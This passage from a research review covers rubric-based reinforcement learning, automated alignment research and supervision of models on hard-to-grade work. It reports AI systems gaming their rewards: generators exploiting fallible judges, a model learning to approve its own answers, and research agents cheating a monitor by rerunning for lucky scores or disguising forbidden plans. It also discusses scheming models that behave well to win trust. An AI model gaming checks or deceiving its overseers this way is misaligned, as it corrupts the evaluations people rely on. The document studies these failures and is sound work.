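Calling three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the generator itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that it might write next. The team put the rubric in the generator's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

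Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A Δ of −0.1 means a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric. As Δ approaches zero, the generator writes more as it would if given the rubric.

This is useful because the generator was already good at following a rubric when it was included in the prompt. Before training, the reference judges scored the medical model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38. Answers written with the rubric were therefore a much better standard for comparison, and their quality did not decline during training.

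In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score. The training verifier's reward kept rising to the end or nearly to the end, even in the runs where quality had started to fall. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the peak of Δ would have given a reference score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for stopping where the training reward was highest.

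The signal measures whether the generator has learned the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric has the wrong criteria.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. To separate this problem from verifier error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three reference judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

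The judges' ratings without the rubric explain most of this reversal:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more but wrote answers nearly three times as long, with more false claims in them. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing every way an answer could be misleading or padded is much harder than listing the facts it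 should contain.

The team acknowledges that this evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. The judges without the rubric were also instructed to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which may explain some of the reversal. No physicians compared the answers. The result is still a serious warning, because few patients would want a longer answer with more errors.

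The same training run raised the model's HealthBench score by about ten points, so HealthBench did not reveal the problem. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight is for including something. A test with different rubrics can expose a verifier's errors but still have the same omissions as the training rubrics. When the judges compared answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, they preferred the original model about 57% of the time, excluding ties, so the decline was milder on these questions.

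A stronger verifier helped with both problems but did not solve the second. In medicine, overall quality dropped more than twice as much with the weak verifier as with the strong one. In science, the model trained with the strong verifier came closest to matching the original, but won only 37.6% of comparisons against it when they were judged without the rubric.

### Which shortcuts a model finds first

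With an ordinary judge, it is hard to say which bias a generator is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known bias in the reward:

biased reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains the planted feature and 0 if not. The features were certain words, a particular format, a blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Each of the eight training runs paired one feature with one of two task sets, instruction following or health questions. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the generator began optimizing for the bonus instead of quality.

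Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, which began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The team measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the instruction-following runs, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). In the health runs, too, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher.

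This is probably because GRPO reinforces any feature that appears more often in successful outputs, so the feature can become more common before the generator has learned to use it as a shortcut. A rubric may make answers longer in the same way, because answers that cover more points are usually longer.

After that, shortcuts seemed to spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. When asked to, the generator produced the format only 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time, and the format spread most slowly. A shortcut that takes longer to appear can still do more damage. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8% to 47.4%, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%.

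The exact numbers may not carry over to real judges, because they come from only six cases of hacking and a large planted bonus. But they are some reason to check first for habits that are already common in good answers, such as extra headings or disclaimers, since these may be the easiest to mistake for quality.

### Checklists and partial credit

Asking a fallible verifier smaller questions is a simple way to get more reliable verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Soft-RLVR, in which a language model turns each instruction into a checklist, a verifier marks each item, and the reward is the share of items passed. The paper's example is a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors and reasons, ending in "Happy reading!" An answer that does everything except name the authors earns 0.8.

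The team trained Cohere's Command R7B on about 56,000 prompts and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so the verifier played no part in scoring the test. The score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter verifier and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training directly on the program's checks gave 88.9%.

A checklist can help because the smaller verifier judged individual requirements more accurately than whole answers. It credited 87% of the requirements that answers met and 28% of those they missed. When it judged whole answers, it accepted 48% of those that met every requirement and 34% of those that did not. Some of its rejections of answers that met every requirement may have been reasonable, because the verifier could object to an answer's meaning while the program checked only explicit rules.

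If an instruction has five requirements, a complete answer gets an average checklist score of 0.87, and an answer that misses one requirement gets (4 × 0.87 + 0.28)/5, or about 0.75. The difference of 0.12 is slightly less than the 0.14 from judging the whole answer. But if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of a checklist score is only about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for a single pass-or-fail verdict. The checklist therefore gives a much clearer signal, even though incomplete answers still score fairly high.

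This advantage shrinks as the verifier improves. The checklist beat whole-answer judgments by 84.2% to 80.8% with the smaller verifier, but fell slightly behind with the larger one, at 85.0% to 85.6%.

Dash and colleagues could also separate errors in the checklist from errors in the verifier, because their data included the true requirements. At an earlier point in training, the smaller verifier produced a score of 82.4% with a generated checklist and 85.9% with the true requirements, while the checking program produced 87.2%. The checklist thus accounted for about 3.5 points of the shortfall and the verifier for 1.3, so improving the checklist would have helped more.

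A checklist does not make up for a bad verifier, however. Training brought no improvement when a frozen copy of the original model marked the answers. When the generator marked its own answers, and its marking changed as it trained, it learned to approve almost everything and its IFEval score fell to 55.1%. Adding labelled examples, repeated votes and a penalty for generous marking prevented this and raised the score to 77.0%, but this required some reliable labels.

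These results show that a model can learn to follow instructions from checklist scores that are sometimes wrong. They are weaker evidence that the method works for questions such as the one about the cough, where the hard part is deciding what belongs on the checklist.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a generator can earn credit by opening every reply with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step to make such shortcuts less reliable. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable.

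The shortcut still raises the reward on average, but less consistently. An answer that beats the others on only one criterion loses its advantage whenever that criterion is dropped, while one that is better in many ways usually stays ahead. Yang's team offers this as an intuition about why the method might work, not an established explanation.

GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest science model peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. The average score over the last third of training was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. In medicine, the corresponding averages were 28.2% and 30.1%.

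Dropout therefore slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a much better model than training to the end with dropout. Dropout is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is, and it adds almost no overhead.

The gains in medicine may also be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The team ran only one dropout setting twice, on a medium-sized medical model, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The gains in medicine were at most three points, so differences between runs could explain all of them. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

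One variation drops similar criteria together. If two criteria both ask for clear organisation and each has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the shortcut usually still earns reward. Dropping them as a block removes that reward half of the time. This variation scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately in all six reported comparisons. But the largest gain was for the model that was run more than once, and its earlier pair of runs gave the opposite result.

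The team also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones. This scored 27.0% in medicine, worse than the unchanged rubric. The criteria that separate answers most may be the ones the generator is currently learning to exploit.

### A critic that looks for one fault

Dropout and checklists still depend on someone having written the right criteria. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the critic, to identify one probable fault in each answer. An outside check then determines whether the fault is real. The critic earns a reward if it is, and the generator earns one if it isn't. If the critic always found the worst fault, the generator could succeed only by meeting every requirement, including ones nobody had listed.

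The team tested this on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check the claims that the critic picked out. Training this way raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%, with 77,000 checks. Checking every fact during training took 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%. Training against a fixed reward model, which scores the whole text without looking anything up, reached 72.3%. The same automatic fact-checker supplied the training signal and the final scores, so any errors it made could have inflated the result.

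The method also helped with programming, where the critic proposed a test that the program might fail. The average score over several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Ordinary training on the existing tests gave 52.3 and 55.9.

The critic has to keep learning. With a frozen critic, a smaller model wrote biographies containing about 18 correct facts on average, compared with about 22 when the critic kept training. The share of facts that were correct was slightly higher with the frozen critic, 82.5% compared with 81.7%, but only because the model wrote less, which the frozen critic had made a safe strategy.

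The outside check matters even more. When the team replaced the check's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell below that of the untrained model. This limits how much a critic can help with the cough question. It could catch a false claim about antibiotics that no rubric had mentioned, because someone can look up whether the claim is true. But if it flagged the reply as too alarming, another fallible judge would have to decide whether that was right.

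### Revising the rubric during training

The remaining option is to change the rubric as the generator changes. A developer, or a model acting for them, compares recent answers with earlier ones, looks for faults that the rubric misses, and adds criteria against them. If replies about coughs have tripled in length, the new rubric might penalise repetition. This fills gaps in the rubric and, unlike using a critic, doesn't require an outside source to confirm each fault.

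Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a rubric written before training misses faults that appear only later. As next steps, they suggest updating rubrics, adding criteria against specific faults, and changing the balance of weights, but they tested none of these. Their experiments therefore support the case for revising rubrics but do not show how well revision works.

Revising the rubric also makes progress harder to measure. A generator's score may fall because its answers got worse or because the new rubric is stricter. To tell which, the developer would need to score old and new answers on the same rubric. The developer would also need to have some answers judged without any rubric, since the revised one will still leave things out.

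## Checking scientific and research work

A rubric can only reflect someone's opinion of what a good answer contains. Some research can instead be checked by experiment, such as by testing whether a program runs faster or a compound forms. These tests are more useful for trial and error when they give results quickly and measure more of what makes the work good.

| What settles the question | Example | Time for one round | What the score misses |
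|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Does a new training method raise a benchmark score? | Minutes to days | Whether the benchmark measures the right thing |
| Laboratory result | Does a predicted compound form? | Hours to months, or years for a clinical trial | Mistakes in the measurement, and whether the result matters |
| Later outcome | Do other researchers build on a paper? | Months to decades | Good work that few people noticed, and influential work that was wrong |
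| Expert judgement alone | Which of two proposals is more promising? | Minutes to hours | Whatever the experts misjudge |

### Searching against a computed score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known example of search with an automatic score. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs the new versions and scores them with tests written for the task, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. Anyone can confirm that the method works by checking the algebra.

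In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar search to AI safety in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

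Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then wrote a short paper describing its next method. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and used no benchmark data or help from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. It had to write each paper before seeing that method's results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

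The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, if a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero.

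For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which another model generates new scenarios and tests the trained model over several turns. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The weakest part of the scoring was the check for side effects. A method failed only if the model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Scores on IFEval, the test of instruction following, fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, but their consistency suggests that the methods did make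 the model worse at following instructions.

### How the agents compared with researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues tested the human ideas as written, so the researchers never saw a score and could not improve their methods. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and some of the highest scores are partly luck. The comparison still shows that fast feedback and many cheap attempts can beat a single attempt by an expert. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

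A second test better measured the value of human direction. The team compared 30 new runs, in which agents started from the researchers' ideas and worked to improve them, with 30 runs in which agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, so people's ideas about the method added little once they had chosen the failure and the benchmarks.

A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In others, the agent imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. These counts include only cheating that the monitor detected.

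The team also tried using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet was optimising the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

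Agents can also be good at choosing which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out, so the model's coding ability mattered less. Each run was limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours in total. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

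The choice of measure strongly affects how fast progress seems. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Both figures describe work on problems that the models did not choose themselves.

### Waiting for the laboratory

Laboratory experiments allow trial and error on questions that no program can answer. In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples, including a mobile robot that searched for better light-driven catalysts by varying ten quantities at once.

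Physical results still have to be measured, and the measurements can be wrong. A-Lab, for example, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. If a training loop rewarded every reported success, the AI could learn to make samples that the lab's software misidentifies as successes, just as a generator learns to exploit a fallible judge.

Few AI research systems have such a check inside the loop. Ding's team examined 24 systems, mostly for computational research, and classed nine as running a full research cycle without human help. Seven of the nine only repeated runs mechanically, and an eighth had no outside check on its authors' claim. The ninth, a materials-science system called CAMEO, dates from 2020, before research agents ran on language models. The sample is small and contains few laboratory systems, and raters agreed less often about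 autonomy than about which files a team had released. Of the 24 systems, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records that another team would need to reproduce a run.

One way to avoid the wait is to use experiments that are finished but unpublished. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Scoring takes seconds, and the model should not have seen the results in training because they are not public.

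But 21 results are too few for a precise score. If each gave one yes-or-no answer and a model got 15 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 48% to 89%. A developer who trained the model on these results would also need new ones to test it, and getting each new result takes as long as running the experiment that produces it.

### Ranking ideas that nobody has tested

Scientists usually have more ideas than they can test, so a system that ranked hypotheses well would save a lot of laboratory time. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose hypotheses and debate which of two is better. Each hypothesis gains or loses rating points depending on the outcome, as a chess player does after a game.

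Google found that higher-rated answers to multiple-choice science questions were more often correct. Laboratory tests also supported some of the system's proposals, including existing drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. But the first result covers only questions that people had already answered, and the second shows that the system can produce good hypotheses, not that it ranks them above bad ones. To test the ranking, a laboratory would have to try low-rated hypotheses as well, ideally without knowing the ratings.

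There is some reason to doubt models' judgement here. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier chemistry system, ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones. GPT-4 is very old, so this is weak evidence about current models. But it shows why a ranking needs an outside test.

Later outcomes could provide a way to check research. *TastyBench* measured research taste by how quickly a paper gathered citations, and asked models to predict from summaries which of two papers would gather them faster. The models did badly, but the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable, its software is useful or its claim is wrong. A model trained to predict citations could learn to recognise fashionable topics instead of good research.

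### Training on plans from published papers

Published papers are another source of feedback. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used them to train a model to write research plans, without running any of the experiments. For each paper, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced and listed requirements for a good plan. A second model selected the best ten. The machine-learning part of the data covered 6,872 papers.

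The generator, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, received only the problem. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plan against each requirement. The grader also checked for seven common faults, such as vagueness or excessive cost, and gave credit for a requirement only if it found none. The reward was mainly the share of requirements that earned credit. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so the team let the model reason at any length but penalised final plans over a strict length limit.

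Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the problems. This is good evidence of improvement, because the experts played no part in training. The team also had several leading models grade plans in medicine and other fields, and found relative gains of 12% to 22%. These graders again used requirements extracted from papers, so their grades are weaker evidence.

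It is somewhat surprising that a frozen copy worked as the grader, since Dash and colleagues found no improvement when a frozen copy of their much smaller model graded its answers. Goel's grader may have worked because its requirements came from a finished paper, which gave it information the generator lacked. The larger model may also have been a better judge.

Requirements taken from a paper can favour the paper's own method. One problem asks for a system that improves the instructions AI models read before using software tools. One of its ten requirements is that the system must decide when to stop by comparing consecutive versions of the instructions. Another way of stopping might work as well but would earn no credit. The experts approved 84% of the requirements, so roughly one or two in each list of ten are doubtful.

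Nobody carried out the plans, so the strongest evidence that the trained model's plans are better is that experts preferred them. The experts also thought these plans were more likely to succeed, which is encouraging, but they could be wrong about that too.

### When experts are the only check

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well experts agree about research proposals and whether models can predict their choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

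Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, the judgements researchers were very confident in matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. But agreement across all judgements fell slightly, to 49%. Discussion may therefore have helped researchers recognise when their judgement was reliable, without improving their judgements overall. The 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons, so it may be partly due to chance.

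The discussions showed why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading could resolve many of these disagreements. It would not necessarily settle the 23% in which they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or the 21% in which they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

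For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores from different researchers, because different people had often rated the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

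Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability a, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree just as often but be right less often. Even these selected labels may therefore be wrong for one pair in eight or more.

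The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18 pairs, the models often preferred the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

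Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the benchmark, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and small differences between models mean little. But the results suggest that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks but poor at predicting which proposals experts prefer.

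The benchmark may underestimate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and did better with more effort. Baig and colleagues also measured agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals led to better research.

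The results for the automated researchers and for TASTE are compatible. An agent that searches for a training method gets a new score after each attempt and can abandon a bad idea within an hour, whereas a model that chooses between proposals has to predict what will matter without any feedback. Sherburn's tasks reward taste in designing experiments for a given problem, while TASTE comes closer to testing the choice of problem.

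Ordinary office work can also depend on expert judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

### Judging the work and judging how it came about

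If experts cannot reliably judge a piece of research, they may still be able to judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes these two approaches. An employer, for example, can check an accountant's figures or rely on the accountant's training and past record. With AI, evaluating the output means reading the research, perhaps with help from other models. Evaluating the process means studying the system that wrote it, including its internal workings and its behavior on tasks that people can check.

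Help from models may not be enough when the reader lacks the background. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that it would let average online crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory. A good record on easy tasks is useful only if the model behaves similarly on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. That record could also mislead people if the model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well to gain trust while secretly pursuing other aims. Carlsmith therefore thinks that people would need much stronger evidence if they suspected scheming.

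He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether the data fit a hypothesis or whether a calculation is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether the argument is convincing, and people have been much worse at reaching agreement this way.

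Carlsmith is optimistic because much AI safety research resembles normal science. If AI can safely do a lot of experimental work, people can use that work to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For instance, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how models generalise, or on which methods help people find mistakes in research.

Chen and colleagues' results support the first step of this plan, at least for tasks where the goal is to improve a numerical score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for building many more safety benchmarks so that AI can do more of this work. People would still decide which measures to improve, and some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

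Those choices involve more judgement than is apparent from the final score. Before including a benchmark, Chen's team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They also decided which ten failures to study and how large a loss of other abilities to accept. An agent can improve a score efficiently even if one of these choices was a mistake.

### Ten papers and one assumption

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* questions whether many good experiments add up to a sound conclusion. Before deploying a new model, a developer has to estimate the probability that it is scheming. No experiment can measure this safely and directly, so the developer has to combine indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and studies of the model's internal workings. The paper argues that human judgement is systematically unreliable on this kind of task.

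The evidence can mislead even if every experiment is correct. In the paper's example, AI agents write ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the combined evidence would be very strong. But they might all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not. A safe model would pass all ten studies, and a scheming model would pass each one 20% of the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 0.2^10, so after ten passes the chance of scheming is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every study. The chance of scheming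 after ten passes is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

Running 100 more studies based on the same theory would leave this figure at 9%. The developer can lower the figure only by testing the theory or finding evidence that does not depend on it.

AI agents already show signs of producing closely related research. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique from one earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Agents can explore more widely when required to. When the team accepted only methods that a model judged novel, benchmark scores were as good or better. In the separate Petri audits, the new method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

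Shared assumptions are also common in human science. One example in the paper is the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They had time to wait for better evidence, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a model may not.

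This is a strong objection to relying on the volume of automated research, but it doesn't defeat Carlsmith's plan. He proposes using experiments to improve evaluation, which could include looking for and testing shared assumptions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether experiments on current models can expose the assumptions that will matter for more capable ones. Carlsmith's argument that people are good at evaluating normal science applies to each of the ten papers, but much less to the overall judgement drawn from them.

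Researchers could now partly test how well different methods of review find errors in research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes an experiment in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The first team knows where the errors are, so it can measure how many each method of review misses. It could also plant the same false assumption in ten papers and see whether reviewers lower their confidence in all of them. Errors that neither team would think of are the hardest to test for this way.

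## When nobody can grade the hardest cases

Planted errors can show how well reviewers catch mistakes, but they don't give a developer a score for training a model on work that nobody can grade. The developer can instead train on easier cases, search for labels that are coherent according to the model, or have a stronger model help a weak judge. Each approach relies on an assumption that is hardest to test on the cases where the developer most needs it to be true.

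### Training on easier cases

Suppose a company wants a model that writes chemistry research plans. Its experts can grade a plan for a one-week experiment but not one for a ten-year programme. The company trains the model on one-week plans and hopes the skill carries over to longer ones. This carry-over is called easy-to-hard generalisation. The company is assuming that planning a long programme takes more of the same skill rather than a different one.

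Skills carry over to somewhat harder problems of the same kind. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of a planning task and testing them on more complex ones. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning helped on the harder problems, and GRPO helped most. But training on a procedure in one form barely improved performance, and sometimes reduced it, when the same procedure appeared in a different form.

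*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that training helped considerably less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. Good results on one-month plans would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can plan ten-year programmes.

Some people are more optimistic because models that train heavily on checkable tasks have also become good at fuzzy ones, such as writing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this skill is better explained by developers also training the models on similar fuzzy tasks, with feedback from people or other models. It concludes that developers need better ways to evaluate the hard task itself before they can trust training on an easier one. This may be possible even when they can't grade enough of the hard task to train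 on it directly, because testing takes far fewer labels than training. For example, experts who could never grade thousands of ten-year programmes might manage to spend a week on each of thirty.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Often people can label the hard cases, only badly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

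PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. The student is more accurate than its supervisor but still makes 50% more mistakes than it would if trained on correct labels. The PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 percentage points. Calculating the PGR also requires correct labels, so it can't be done for a task that nobody can grade.

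Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by adding two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student, with each model labelling examples for the next. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to judging open-ended work, students usually recovered only about 10%.

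A student can outperform its teacher if it already has the right concept and the teacher's mistakes are hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. But when a student was much stronger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes.

They reduced this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains the method. Suppose the student thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and the supervisor labels it false. Ordinary training pushes the student toward "false", while the extra term rounds its 90% up to 100% and pushes it toward "true". On the language questions, this raised the PGR for the largest gap from about 25% to nearly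 80%. The term would also strengthen the student's confident mistakes, so it helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

The experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. They have also read plenty of human-level work, but no such examples exist for tasks beyond human ability. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in later studies, students with weak supervisors still performed worse than models trained on correct labels. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and treats deciding which weak labels to trust as the main problem.

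### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), assumes that a model already understands a concept such as mathematical correctness and only needs to apply it consistently. It takes a set of claims and searches for true-or-false labels with a high score:

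U = α·P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. To calculate it, the algorithm hides one label at a time, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and adds up the results. I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I and usually starts at 50.

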